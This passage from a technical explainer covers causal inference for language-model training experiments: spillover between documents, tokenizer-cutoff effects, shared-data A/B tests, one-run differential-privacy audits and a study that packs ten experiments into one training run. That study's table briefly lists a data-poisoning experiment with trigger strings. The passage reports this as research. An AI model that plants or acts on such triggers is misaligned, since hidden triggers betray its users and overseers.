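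Exact matching is also fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the matches in an existing catalogue of sequences memorized by Pythia, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems. They also found that by step 10,000 the one-billion-weight model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in sequences it eventually memorized, well before it could reproduce many of them in full.

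Repetition probably hides the effect of order as well. Eichin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most verbatim memorization involves texts that occur many times in the training data. If copies of a licence notice are scattered through the run, the position of one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on that text. An exact-match count also includes text so predictable that the model could complete it without having trained on it.

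The plot could easily miss a gradual change, because it compares the overall distribution of counts and ignores the order of the batches. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4.75 memorized sequences per batch at the start of training to 5.25 at the end. The variance of the counts would be about 5.02 instead of 5, and the plot would look almost identical. Pythia's run contains about 286,000 batches of the size used in the plot, so comparing the average counts in the first and second halves would detect the rise at about 30 standard errors.

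Word-for-word memorization can depend on timing too. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when training was restarted from different checkpoints with new texts inserted, the later checkpoints memorized longer passages word for word. Biderman, Pythia's lead author, now accepts that order matters. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that better methods have since confirmed the original hypothesis, and cites both Lesci and Kuditipudi. The Poisson result still suggests that a text's position in an ordinary shuffled run makes little difference to whether the finished model can recite it.

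### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Researchers can also use other arbitrary features of a run this way, such as the cutoff for the tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. A common method for building its vocabulary, called byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, such as 32,000. The next candidate is much like the last one added, but the model receives it as two tokens, as if "hello" were split into "he" and "llo".

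Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this cutoff to find out how having its own token affects the probability a model gives to a string of characters. Their method, called regression discontinuity, fits

Y = f(rank) + ψW,

where Y is the average log-probability of the string, f is a smooth function of its place in the queue, and W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if not. The jump at the cutoff, ψ, is the estimated effect. The key assumption is continuity, which means that average log-probability would change smoothly with rank if there were no cutoff.

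They used a window of 5,000 candidates around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million weights (not counting the embeddings, which convert tokens to numbers), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The gap of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as likely. In a model with 850 million weights, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable in windows narrower than 500 candidates but stable in windows with at least 1,000 on each side.

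This approach doesn't require training a second model with a different vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish the list of candidates that just missed the cutoff. The result applies most directly to strings near the cutoff and less directly to very common words, which enter the vocabulary early.

### Held-out texts change too

Whether a string has its own token can also affect other strings. If "hello" loses its token, the model trains more on "he" and "llo", which also appear in other words. Batches have the same problem, as did the articles about the invented country. In the example above, difference-in-differences subtracts the whole 0.12 fall in the held-out loss, including any part caused by training on the batch itself.

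Lesci and colleagues implicitly assume no interference when they write Y_c(x; ∞). When they formalize an older method that trains many models with and without a given text, they explicitly assume that one text has a negligible average effect on held-out texts. That is plausible for one sequence among nearly 100 million, but less so for a block of 1,000 steps, which contains about 1% of the deduplicated data. Removing the block could noticeably change the loss on held-out texts, and the profile can't show by how much.

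Eichin and colleagues measure these influences more directly. They split the change in a text's loss at each training step into separate contributions:

change in loss on x = Σ_z (influence of training text z) + momentum + weight decay.

Momentum is the part of the update carried over from earlier steps, and weight decay routinely shrinks the weights. Interference is the influence of the other texts in the batch on x. Pythia's developers didn't release the optimizer's state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated single updates at saved checkpoints and left out the momentum term.

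From about step 256, the other training data pushed up the loss on memorized texts that occurred more than five times. For rarer memorized texts and unmemorized texts, the direction of the updates was close to neutral on average. Even a slight influence at each step could add up to a substantial change over 143,000 steps.

Training on other texts can also make a held-out text harder to predict. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in models that train repeatedly on the same strings. The loss on a held-out string falls while the model learns the general rules of the language, then rises as the model begins to memorize the other strings. Suppose the loss falls to 1.0 and then rises to 1.2, but would have ended at 0.9 if the string had been in the training set. Comparing the final values gives a memorization effect of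 0.3, but 0.2 of that comes from the rise in the held-out string's loss. The paper therefore proposes a second measure that uses the held-out string's lowest loss, 1.0, as the baseline, which gives an effect of 0.1.

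## Interference: direct, indirect and total effects

An aid experiment in Kenya shows how much spillover can distort a comparison within a group. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers chose villages at random, then gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each one. Three years later, recipients consumed an average of $235 a month, neighbours who had received nothing consumed $188, and households in villages where nobody received money consumed $217.

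Compared with people in villages without grants, recipients were only $18 a month ahead and their neighbours were $29 behind, so a comparison within the treated villages makes the grant seem to be worth $47 a month. The treated villages averaged $211, slightly less than the villages without grants. A single training run is like one treated village, and a control run is like a village without grants.

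### Defining the three effects

Let Wᵢ = 1 if the experimenter treats unit i, and Wᵢ = 0 if not. With interference, a unit's outcome can depend on all n assignments. Write Yⱼ(Wᵢ = 1) for the outcome of unit j when unit i receives the treatment and all the other assignments stay as the coins left them. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, use the standard definition of the direct effect:

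direct = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(Wᵢ = 1) − Yᵢ(Wᵢ = 0)].

E is an average over the coin flips, because including an article may help more or less depending on which other articles were included. According to *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017), this kind of average remains well defined under interference and equals the ordinary average treatment effect when there is none.

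Their indirect effect follows the same pattern, but it counts what treating one unit does to all the others:

indirect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[Yⱼ(Wᵢ = 1) − Yⱼ(Wᵢ = 0)].

The inner sum is not divided by the number of units affected, so very small influences can add up. If including one article lowers the loss on each of 999 others by 0.001, the indirect effect is about −1.0.

The total effect compares two fixed patterns, everyone treated and no one treated:

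total = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)].

*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) treats the total effect as a different kind of quantity from the direct and indirect effects. The total effect doesn't involve random assignment, whereas the direct and indirect effects are averages over possible assignments and can change with the treated share.

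### Raising the treated share slightly

Let μ(p) be the expected average outcome when independent coin flips treat each unit with probability p. Hu and colleagues prove that

dμ/dp = direct(p) + indirect(p).

To see why, give each unit k its own probability pₖ. Because unit k's coin is independent of the others, the expected outcome of unit i is

pₖ E[Yᵢ(Wₖ = 1)] + (1 − pₖ) E[Yᵢ(Wₖ = 0)].

This is a straight line in pₖ, and its slope is the expected effect of unit k's treatment on unit i. The effect of raising all the probabilities together is the sum of these slopes. The terms where k = i make up the direct effect, and the rest make up the indirect effect. The proof requires no assumptions about how the units influence one another. If the direct effect is −0.3 and the indirect effect is −1.0 when half the documents are included, raising the share to 51% would lower the average loss by about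 0.013.

The total effect is the sum of all such small steps from zero to one:

total = μ(1) − μ(0) = ∫₀¹ [direct(p) + indirect(p)] dp.

A run that includes half the documents provides information about the steps near p = 0.5. The others may be quite different. Hu and colleagues give the example of a population in which 30% of people are immunized, where the indirect effect of another vaccination would probably differ from the effect at 50%. They illustrate this kind of herd immunity with the formula

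Y = 1 − (1 − s)²(1 − W/2),

where s is the treated share among a unit's neighbours. The total effect is 1, since the outcome is 0 when nobody receives the treatment and 1 when everybody does. With many neighbours, the local effects are approximately as follows.

| Treated share | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 1.71 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

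Scaling the effect of a small change up to the full range would give twice the right answer at 10% and about an eighth of it at 90%. Training text plausibly has diminishing returns of this sort, because the hundredth article about a country usually adds less than the first.

### An example with one spillover term

The simplest model with interference is

loss = a + b × (own treatment) + c × (treated share).

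Included and held-out documents come from the same run, so they have the same treated share S. The difference between the groups is

(a + b + cS) − (a + cS) = b.

If the experimenter includes every document, the loss is a + b + c, and if none, it is a. The total effect is therefore b + c, and the comparison within the run misses c entirely. (Strictly, the direct effect is b + c/n, because treating one unit also raises the share by 1/n, but with a thousand documents this hardly matters.)

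In the earlier example of the invented country, including half the articles lowered the loss from 3.0 to 2.2 on the included articles and 2.5 on the held-out ones, so b = −0.3 and c = −1.0 in this model. Including all thousand articles would lower the loss by 1.3, more than four times the 0.3 difference within the run. The table compares this case with two others that have the same b.

| | c | Included | Held out | Difference within run | Total effect |
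|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spillover | −1.0 | 2.20 | 2.50 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| No spillover | 0 | 2.70 | 3.00 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Cancelling spillover | +0.3 | 2.85 | 3.15 | −0.3 | 0 |

If c were above 0.3, adding the articles would make the model worse at predicting them on average, even though it would still predict the included ones better than the held-out ones.

The held-out loss differs from row to row, so anyone who knew a could calculate c. But a is the loss of a model trained without any of the articles, and measuring it requires a control run.

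Even knowing a is enough only if the formula includes the right terms. Karwa and colleagues show that a general formula also needs an interaction term, because spillover may affect treated and untreated units differently. Suppose the articles repeat many of the same facts, so that including one matters less when the others are included. The formula then needs the term d × (own treatment) × (treated share), the difference within the run becomes b + dS, and the total effect becomes b + c + d. With b = −0.5, c = −1.0 and d = 0.4, the losses at a share of one half are again 2.2 and 2.5, but the total effect is −1.1 instead of −1.3.

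Without a formula, an experimenter would have to observe documents in the two conditions that define the total effect. If ten other documents affect each document, fair coin flips include a document and all ten others with probability 1 in 2,048, or for about five documents in a pool of 10,000. If every document can affect every other, all the coins would have to land the same way. Karwa and colleagues prove that, under ordinary coin flips, no unbiased estimator avoids this problem without an assumption about how the outcomes are related.

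### How spillover could happen in a shared run

Training on each document adjusts the same weights. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), a study by an advertising company, shows that in a simplified linear model, adding a second body of data moves the best-fitting weights whenever the original model's errors follow a different pattern on the new data. The moved weights then apply to every prediction. Eichin and colleagues provide more direct evidence for language models by estimating how training on one text changes the loss on another.

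Related texts also share content and style, so a model can generalize from included documents to held-out ones, as happened with the lookalike-letter watermarks that Wei, Wang and Jia tested. This generalization makes c negative when the outcome is loss.

Competition for capacity would push c the other way. A model has a fixed number of weights, and storing one text might degrade what it has stored about another. Loss on held-out strings rises while a model memorizes other strings, which fits this explanation, but ordinary overfitting could also cause the rise. It is therefore a conjecture that capacity is important for spillover in a large, varied pretraining run.

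Because of the optimizer's momentum, a batch of treated documents continues to change the weights a few steps later, when the model is training on something else. This follows from how the algorithm works, but the claim that it causes much spillover is conjecture, and the estimates by Eichin and colleagues leave out momentum.

Finally, when the token budget is fixed, adding five billion tokens of stories to a run of 500 billion displaces five billion tokens of other text. If this makes the model slightly worse at included and held-out stories alike, the difference between the groups does not change. A control run would reveal the loss, but the size of the loss would depend on which text replaced the stories in that run. The effect of the displacement on the model is conjecture until someone measures it for the text in question.

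### The test of no effect still works

The earlier randomization test's null hypothesis is that the coin flips changed no document's loss, either directly or through spillover. The test therefore needs no assumption about whether interference exists, as Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012) explain in *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*. A small p-value is valid evidence that the treatment changed at least one document's loss.

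Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect doesn't show how large the total effect is, or even its direction. Bowers and colleagues describe election observers who arrive in randomly chosen villages and drive the people intimidating voters into other villages. Suppose each village would have had ten incidents of intimidation without observers, and all those in the observed half move to the unobserved half. The observed villages then have none and the others have 20 each. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis of no effect, even though the total number of incidents is unchanged.

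The label-shuffling test can also miss a large total effect. If b = 0 and c = −1.0, including half the documents lowers every loss by 0.5, so the test finds no difference between the groups.

Testing for interference is harder. Under the hypothesis of no interference, each document may still respond to its own inclusion in an unknown way, so the experimenter can't fill in the losses under other assignments. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) reviews tests for this purpose. One approach fixes the assignments of some units and reshuffles the rest. For example, if articles came in pairs on the same topic, an experimenter could check whether the loss was lower on held-out articles whose partner was included in training. This could detect spillover within pairs, but not an effect that reaches every document equally.

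### Randomizing clusters and varying the share

If spillover occurs mostly between related documents, an experimenter can randomize those documents as a group. Suppose the thousand articles cover 20 invented countries, with 50 articles each, and a coin flip for each country decides whether all its articles go into the training data. Each article's most closely related articles are then included or held out along with it.

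In the linear example, suppose 80% of the spillover comes from articles about the same country. The difference between included and held-out countries is then b + 0.8c, or −1.1. This is much closer to the total effect of −1.3 than the −0.3 from randomizing individual articles. The estimate is less precise, though, because the experiment now has 20 randomized units instead of a thousand. Karwa and colleagues find that cluster designs work well when the units that affect one another fall into few clusters, but can be extremely imprecise when they don't.

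The experimenter could also give each country its own treated share, chosen at random from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Comparing held-out articles across countries would then show whether spillover grows linearly with the treated share. The Kenyan experiment was a limited version of this design, with treated shares of 0% and 50% in its villages. Aronow and colleagues caution that the experiment may not show what would happen if every household received money.

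Some effects, such as those of displaced text or a general improvement in the model's English, shift the loss by the same amount for every country. They can't be measured within a single run, however the documents are assigned, so measuring them takes several runs with different treated shares. In the linear model, the average loss over the whole pool is a + (b + c)p, so runs at 25% and 75% would differ by half the total effect. Using small models makes the extra runs practical, but the estimate then applies to small models.

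Unbiased estimates of the indirect effect exist when each unit is assigned by its own coin flip. They compare each unit's assignment with the outcomes of the units it might affect. Hu and colleagues warn that these estimates can be extremely noisy unless each unit affects only a few others.

### Recommendation algorithms that share training data

Companies that recommend videos or products have studied a very similar problem. They compare two algorithms with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one algorithm. Both algorithms usually keep training on data from all users, so each learns from what the other showed people. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

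Their model resembles the example with b and c. Suppose the new algorithm makes better use of any given data, which improves results by b, and also collects more useful data, which would add c if all users had the new algorithm. Switching everyone to it would improve results by b + c. But if the data is equally useful to both algorithms, the shared pool helps both groups equally, and the A/B test measures only b.

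One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. With users split evenly, the test measures b + c/2, because each algorithm has half the data it would have if everyone used it. Having less data can also hurt one algorithm more than the other, which creates a new bias. For a language model, separate training data would require separate weights, and so a second run.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test overstated nearly tenfold how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations. Separating the data and assigning similar users together in clusters both reduced the error. In the main setting, clustering reduced it less than separating the data did and gave less precise estimates, but it avoided the bias from smaller training sets.

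They found signs of the same problem in a test of a large commercial system that randomized whole countries. In a quarter of the test, the new algorithm promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries, and rose more where viewers had watched much of the same material as viewers in treated countries. This correlation across countries is consistent with spillover through the training data, but similar countries may have changed together for other reasons.

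Sharing data can even make an A/B test favour the worse algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so on its own it can get stuck on a poor choice after a few unlucky results. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an algorithm that sometimes tries other options, it learns which one is best without experimenting itself. Its expected losses stay below a fixed limit while the other algorithm's keep growing, so the greedy algorithm looks better in the test.

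The reversal doesn't happen in the cases Li and colleagues analyse where the worse algorithm experiments too much. To detect a reversal, they suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If overall results get worse as its share rises, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

Oh and colleagues compared models trained on shared and separate data with a reference model trained only on data from its own decisions. They measured how far each model's choices were from the reference model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. In simulation, separating the data reduced the divergence from 0.00661 to 0.00080. Adding back the 22% of the other model's records where both models would have picked the same advertisement reduced it further, to 0.00051.

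They also ran a live test for one advertiser. The average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the model trained on shared data and 10.74 for the one trained on separate data. It was 20.02 for a model that kept the other model's records only where its own bid would have been at least as high. That result was the closest to the reference, but it is weak evidence for filtering the records, because the final comparison lasted only three days and the reference model's 95% confidence interval (13.33 to 32.16) overlapped with the intervals for all the others.

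## What one-run privacy audits prove about interference

Privacy researchers have worked out mathematically what an experimenter loses by replacing many training runs with one randomized run. They used to train hundreds of models to measure how much a model reveals about individual training examples, but since 2023 they have had a proven method that needs only one training run.

### Auditing with hundreds of runs

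Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome of training. A randomized training procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible outcomes and any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's data,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, the person's data makes no difference to the outcome. At ε = 1 it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 4 at most 55 times. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to these limits, often one in 100,000, and is zero in the worked examples below.

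The standard private training method, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent. An example's gradient is how far, and in which direction, the example pushes each weight. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient above a set size, adds up the gradients in the batch, and adds random noise to the sum. A proof then gives an upper bound on ε.

Proofs and code can contain mistakes, so auditors also attack the trained model and derive a lower bound on ε from how well the attack works. If the lower bound is above the proven upper bound, something is wrong. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a published refinement of DP-SGD that divided the gradients by the batch size before shrinking them instead of after, and so added far too little noise.

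In the older kind of audit, the auditor picks one example and trains many models with it and many without it. After each run, the auditor guesses from the model whether the example was in the training data. If the guess is "included" for 80% of the models trained on the example and 20% of the others, the example makes this guess four times as likely, so ε is at least ln 4, or 1.39, apart from sampling error. Estimating the two percentages precisely takes hundreds of runs.

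### One coin per canary

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in one run instead of one canary in many runs. The audit has five steps.

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and any other data.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how much its loss fell during training.
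4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

Earlier researchers had also tested many canaries per run, but they treated the guesses as independent without proving that this was valid. Canaries in one run share a model, so a lucky or unlucky run could affect many guesses at once.

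The proof by Steinke and colleagues avoids the assumption by taking the coins one at a time. Before training, each canary has a 50% chance of being in. After seeing the model, the auditor can update this probability with Bayes' rule:

P(included | model) = P(model | included) / [P(model | included) + P(model | excluded)].

Differential privacy says that neither probability on the right can be more than e^ε times the other. The updated probability is therefore at most

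q = e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

The limit holds whatever the earlier coins were, so the auditor can't do better overall than someone who gets each guess right independently with probability q. For r guesses and δ = 0,

P(at least v correct) ≤ P(Binomial(r, q) ≥ v).

Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. Setting q = 0.8 gives ε = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, the same as in the older audit, but some of the 80 may be lucky guesses. If ε were 0.96, q would be 0.723, and the chance of 80 or more correct guesses would be at most 5%. Smaller values of ε make that result even less likely, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.96. With 8,000 correct out of 10,000, the bound would rise to about 1.34.

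Steinke and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 5,000 canaries. The auditor could see the weights at every step and insert artificial gradients. The audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, where the proofs gave upper bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively. At the weakest privacy setting, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. Audits with many runs had given tighter bounds, so much of the gap between the lower and upper bounds probably comes from the one-run method.

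### Valid bounds and tight bounds

An auditor wants a lower bound on ε that is valid, meaning it exceeds the true ε no more often than the stated confidence level allows. A bound of zero is always valid but uninformative, so the auditor also wants the bound to be tight. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) call an audit tight if its bound approaches the true ε as the number of guesses grows, given the best possible canaries and guessing strategy. They show that the many-run audit is valid and tight for every algorithm, while the one-run audit is always valid but tight only for some algorithms.

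A loose audit can miss real faults. Xiang and colleagues audited the flawed version of DP-SGD with their own method and with that of Steinke and colleagues. Their own method detected the violation at every setting they tried, but the Steinke method detected it only where the claimed ε was small.

Interference between canaries can make a one-run audit loose, but an audit can also be loose without it. Steinke and colleagues analysed an idealized case with 100,000 examples, each of which produced a noisy signal that no other example affected. The proven upper bound on ε was 4.38, and the best lower bound from a one-run audit was 2.675, based on 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Xiang and colleagues got almost tight results in similar cases by describing the noise with a curve of possible error rates instead of a single pair of ε and δ. But their proof, unlike that of Steinke and colleagues,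 assumes that the errors in different guesses are independent.

### Three algorithms that leak more than the audit finds

Keinan and colleagues explain the looseness of one-run audits with three toy algorithms. Each has an infinite ε, because changing one record can make an impossible output possible. A tight audit would therefore approach 100% accuracy in its guesses, but even the best one-run auditor does little better than chance.

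"Name and Shame" picks one record at random and publishes it, so the auditor learns everything about one person and nothing about the rest. If there are 100 people and the auditor guesses about each, it will get 50.5 right on average. If it guesses only about the exposed person, it will get one out of one, but a coin flip would do as well half the time, so that score is no evidence of a leak. An auditor with many runs could follow one person, guess only when that person's record was published, and be right every time.

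The "All or Nothing" algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2, or 51% if p is 2%. In 98 runs out of 100, the auditor sees an empty output and cannot tell that the algorithm could have published everything. Any audit with only a few runs has this weakness.

The third algorithm, XOR, outputs 1 if an odd number of canaries went in and 0 if an even number did. Adding or removing any canary flips the output, so an auditor who knew all the other coins could work out the last one with certainty, but the one-run auditor doesn't know them. With three canaries, an output of 1 means that the coins included only A, only B, only C, or all three. A is in two of these four equally likely cases, so the auditor learns nothing about A from the output. The same is true of B and C, and accuracy stays at exactly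 50% however many more canaries the auditor adds.

Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference, a term they adapted from Xiang and colleagues. It also arises in a less contrived algorithm that outputs the number of canaries that went in. If the output is 53 out of 100, the best the auditor can do is guess "included" every time and get 53 right. On average, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + 1/(2√n),

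which is 55% for 100 canaries and 50.5% for 10,000. More canaries give the auditor more guesses but make each guess worse. A language model would behave similarly if each added article lowered the loss on every article equally.

There is also an exact formula for the best possible accuracy when the auditor must guess about every canary:

best accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/n) Σᵢ TVᵢ.

TVᵢ measures how much including canary i changes the probabilities of the possible outputs, while the other canaries' coins stay random. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same with and without the canary, and 1 if no output can occur in both cases. It is a counterpart of the direct effect, computed for the entire output instead of one document's loss. For XOR, TVᵢ is 0 for every canary, because including a canary changes the output from 0 to 1 half the time and from 1 to 0 the other half, which leaves the probabilities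 the same.

### Giving each canary its own weight

In DP-SGD, interference arises when the software adds up the gradients in a batch. One way to prevent it is to use artificial canaries whose gradients each affect a different weight. The auditor can then read each canary's signal from the weight that canary affects.

Xiang and colleagues argue that a good one-run audit needs this kind of separation. An audit tries to measure the noise that protects the data, so it needs many independent draws of that noise. A procedure that outputs 1,000 numbers with separate noise on each can support 1,000 canaries. If it outputs only one number, all 1,000 canaries share a single draw of noise, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that a one-run audit is impossible. Interference also makes the average guess less accurate than the privacy guarantee would allow, which biases the audit's result downward.

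Xiang and colleagues advise against ever using more canaries than there are independent sources of noise, but Keinan and colleagues found that a moderate excess can help. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 weights, 100 steps and a proven ε of 2, and let the auditor make 100 guesses. The average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. With eight, the auditor could guess only on the most extreme signals among 8,000 canaries, and this benefit outweighed the extra interference between canaries. With still more canaries per weight, the interference eventually outweighed the benefit. The argument by Xiang and colleagues concerns average accuracy over all the canaries, so it doesn't account for the advantage of choosing which ones to guess.

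The other remedy is to reveal the true coin after each guess, so the auditor can use it for the next. Suppose ten canaries share a weight and the auditor knows, ignoring noise, that four of them were included. If the first eight coins account for all four, the last two canaries must have been left out. An ordinary auditor can be certain about a group of ten only if all the coins agree, which happens in one group out of 512. The adaptive auditor can make about two certain guesses per group on average. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary bound fell once there were more than five canaries per weight, while the adaptive bound kept improving.

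The adaptive audit is valid because the original proof already allows for knowledge of the earlier coins. Revealing all the other coins before every guess would remove interference, but it would also make the bound invalid. Keinan and colleagues show this with an algorithm that reports the XOR of all the coins correctly with probability q. An auditor who knows all the other coins gets every guess right if the report is correct and every guess wrong otherwise. With ε = 1.10, q is 75%, so three times out of four the auditor would get 100 out of 100 guesses right and wrongly conclude that ε is at least 3.49.

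### When the auditor sees only the final model

Artificial gradients require control over the training software. An auditor who can only add real examples and inspect the finished model gets much weaker results. Steinke and colleagues found that the bound in this setting rose and then fell as they added canaries. They suggest the model lacked the capacity to memorize so many, which would be a form of interference, but they also say better guessing might improve the results.

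Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, tested the effect of better guessing. They trained a second network to predict how the audited model would score on an image without having trained on that image, then compared this prediction with the actual score. In one experiment, all 20,000 training images were canaries, drawn from a pool of 40,000. Better guessing raised the average bound from 0.098 to 0.268, using the higher bound from two one-run methods each time, but all the bounds in the study were still about 0.5 or lower. A low bound can therefore come from a poor guessing method as well as from interference or good privacy.

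### From privacy audits to ordinary training

The guessing game can still test whether inclusion has any effect. If the coins made no difference to the model, each guess would have a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of 80 or more correct out of 100 would be less than one in a billion. This calculation doesn't require private training. Like the label-shuffling test, the test remains valid under interference but can miss an effect that reaches included and held-out documents equally.

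The value of ε means little for an ordinary language model. Training with a fixed seed involves no randomness beyond the coins, so ε is infinite if adding one document changes even one weight. Experimenters usually want to know the size of an average effect, and the formula for best accuracy is more useful here because it applies to any algorithm. It confirms that guessing within one run measures a kind of direct effect.

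The audit fails on two of the toy algorithms only because differential privacy concerns the worst case. "Name and Shame" poses no problem for an experimenter who wants the average effect over 100 documents, because a large effect on one document and none on the other 99 is a small average effect. "All or Nothing" matters only to someone who wants to know what other runs might have produced. Interference remains a problem for anyone who wants the total effect.

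A privacy audit can understate the leak but, apart from sampling error, can't overstate it. The audit measures an average, which can't exceed ε because ε is the maximum over all records, outputs and surrounding datasets. The total effect of a treatment isn't a maximum, so a comparison within one run can err in either direction, as in the earlier example of cancelling spillover.

The remedies for interference are also hard to transfer. Keinan and colleagues note that random gradients already interfere little when a model has many weights, which may be why watermarks made of random strings hardly affected one another. But articles about the same country probably change many of the same weights. Revealing the coin flips one by one would help only if the experimenter had a model of the spillover with which to subtract each revealed article's effect from the losses on the others.

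## Measured spillover when many experiments share a run

Two studies published at ICLR 2026 tried to measure how much spillover a real training run produces. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one run and checked whether the experiments affected one another. Wei and colleagues, who built the Hubble models, inserted texts at random and also trained control models, so they could measure how the insertions changed a model's behaviour on texts it had never seen.

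### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their altered version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, which took 15 days on eight GPUs. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights. The table lists the ten experiments and the comparison each one used.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching fictional facts | 26 million | Public OLMo-2-1B |
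| Arithmetic word problems | 180 million | Public OLMo-2-1B |
| Answers to benchmark questions | 106 million | 10,000 held-out questions |
| Canaries added to chats | 246 million | 34,907 held-out chats |
| Removing memorized passages | 1.1 billion | Public OLMo-2-1B |
| Watermarks made of random noise | 210 million | 1,000 unused noise patterns |
| Poisoning with trigger strings | 235 million | Public OLMo-2-1B, and prompts without the trigger |
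| Replacing whole batches | 19 million | Public OLMo-2-1B |
| News articles | 152 million | No results reported |
| Extra web text | 1.5 billion | No results reported |

Only three of the eight experiments with results had a held-out group inside the run. The other five used the public model as their control. It started from the same initial weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the experiments' changes. Its learning rate followed a schedule for a much longer run, so Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for 10,000 more steps while lowering the rate to zero, as they did with their own model. This control required a tenth as many training steps as a full run.

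The arithmetic experiment needed this control. It replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 synthetic word problems whose solutions took up to ten steps. On one-step problems, the model scored 99.6% and the control 39.2%. On six-step problems, the scores were 40.4% and 4.8%, where guessing gives 4.3%. Even on 12-step problems, the model scored slightly higher than the control, 6.4% against 2.6%. All the test problems were new to the model, so the whole gain is spillover. If each training problem had been randomly included or held out, and the two groups compared within one run, most of this gain would have cancelled out.

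The main argument that the experiments did not interfere with one another is that five of them reproduced earlier findings from separate runs. For example, the model still scored higher on benchmark questions whose answers it had seen, by about one percentage point after four copies and 19 points after 144. Rare tokens were again the easiest canaries to memorize.

Bordt and Pawelczyk describe these as conceptual replications, which reproduce a pattern rather than an exact number. In one of them, they deleted every copy of 1,000 passages that the public model could reproduce. The new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word, compared with 40% in the original study. The gap could come from the different models used in the two studies or from an interaction with the other nine experiments. Replications of this kind can rule out an interaction large enough to reverse a finding, but they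 are poor evidence against one that changes the size of the effect by a third.

An interaction would be even harder to notice in the experiment on fictional facts. Every 1,000 steps, software tested the model and adjusted the number of texts about those facts to keep its knowledge of them close to a target. If another experiment had made the facts easier to learn, the software would have inserted fewer texts, and the final score might have been the same.

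The ten experiments barely changed the model as a whole. Its loss on other web text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control, and its accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%. The accuracy comparison also measures spillover within an experiment, because the training data contained the answers to 17,000 other questions from the same kinds of test. Learning those answers evidently had little effect on accuracy on the held-out questions, though each score has a standard error of about half a point, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

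The treatment was also milder than the 1.8% figure suggests. About 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion changed tokens were ordinary web text from the same source as the text they replaced, so only about 0.55% of the training data was unlike what the model would otherwise have seen.

### What independence means for whole experiments

Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set S of experiments. The effect of experiment i on its own is Yᵢ({i}) − Yᵢ(∅), where ∅ is a run with no experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

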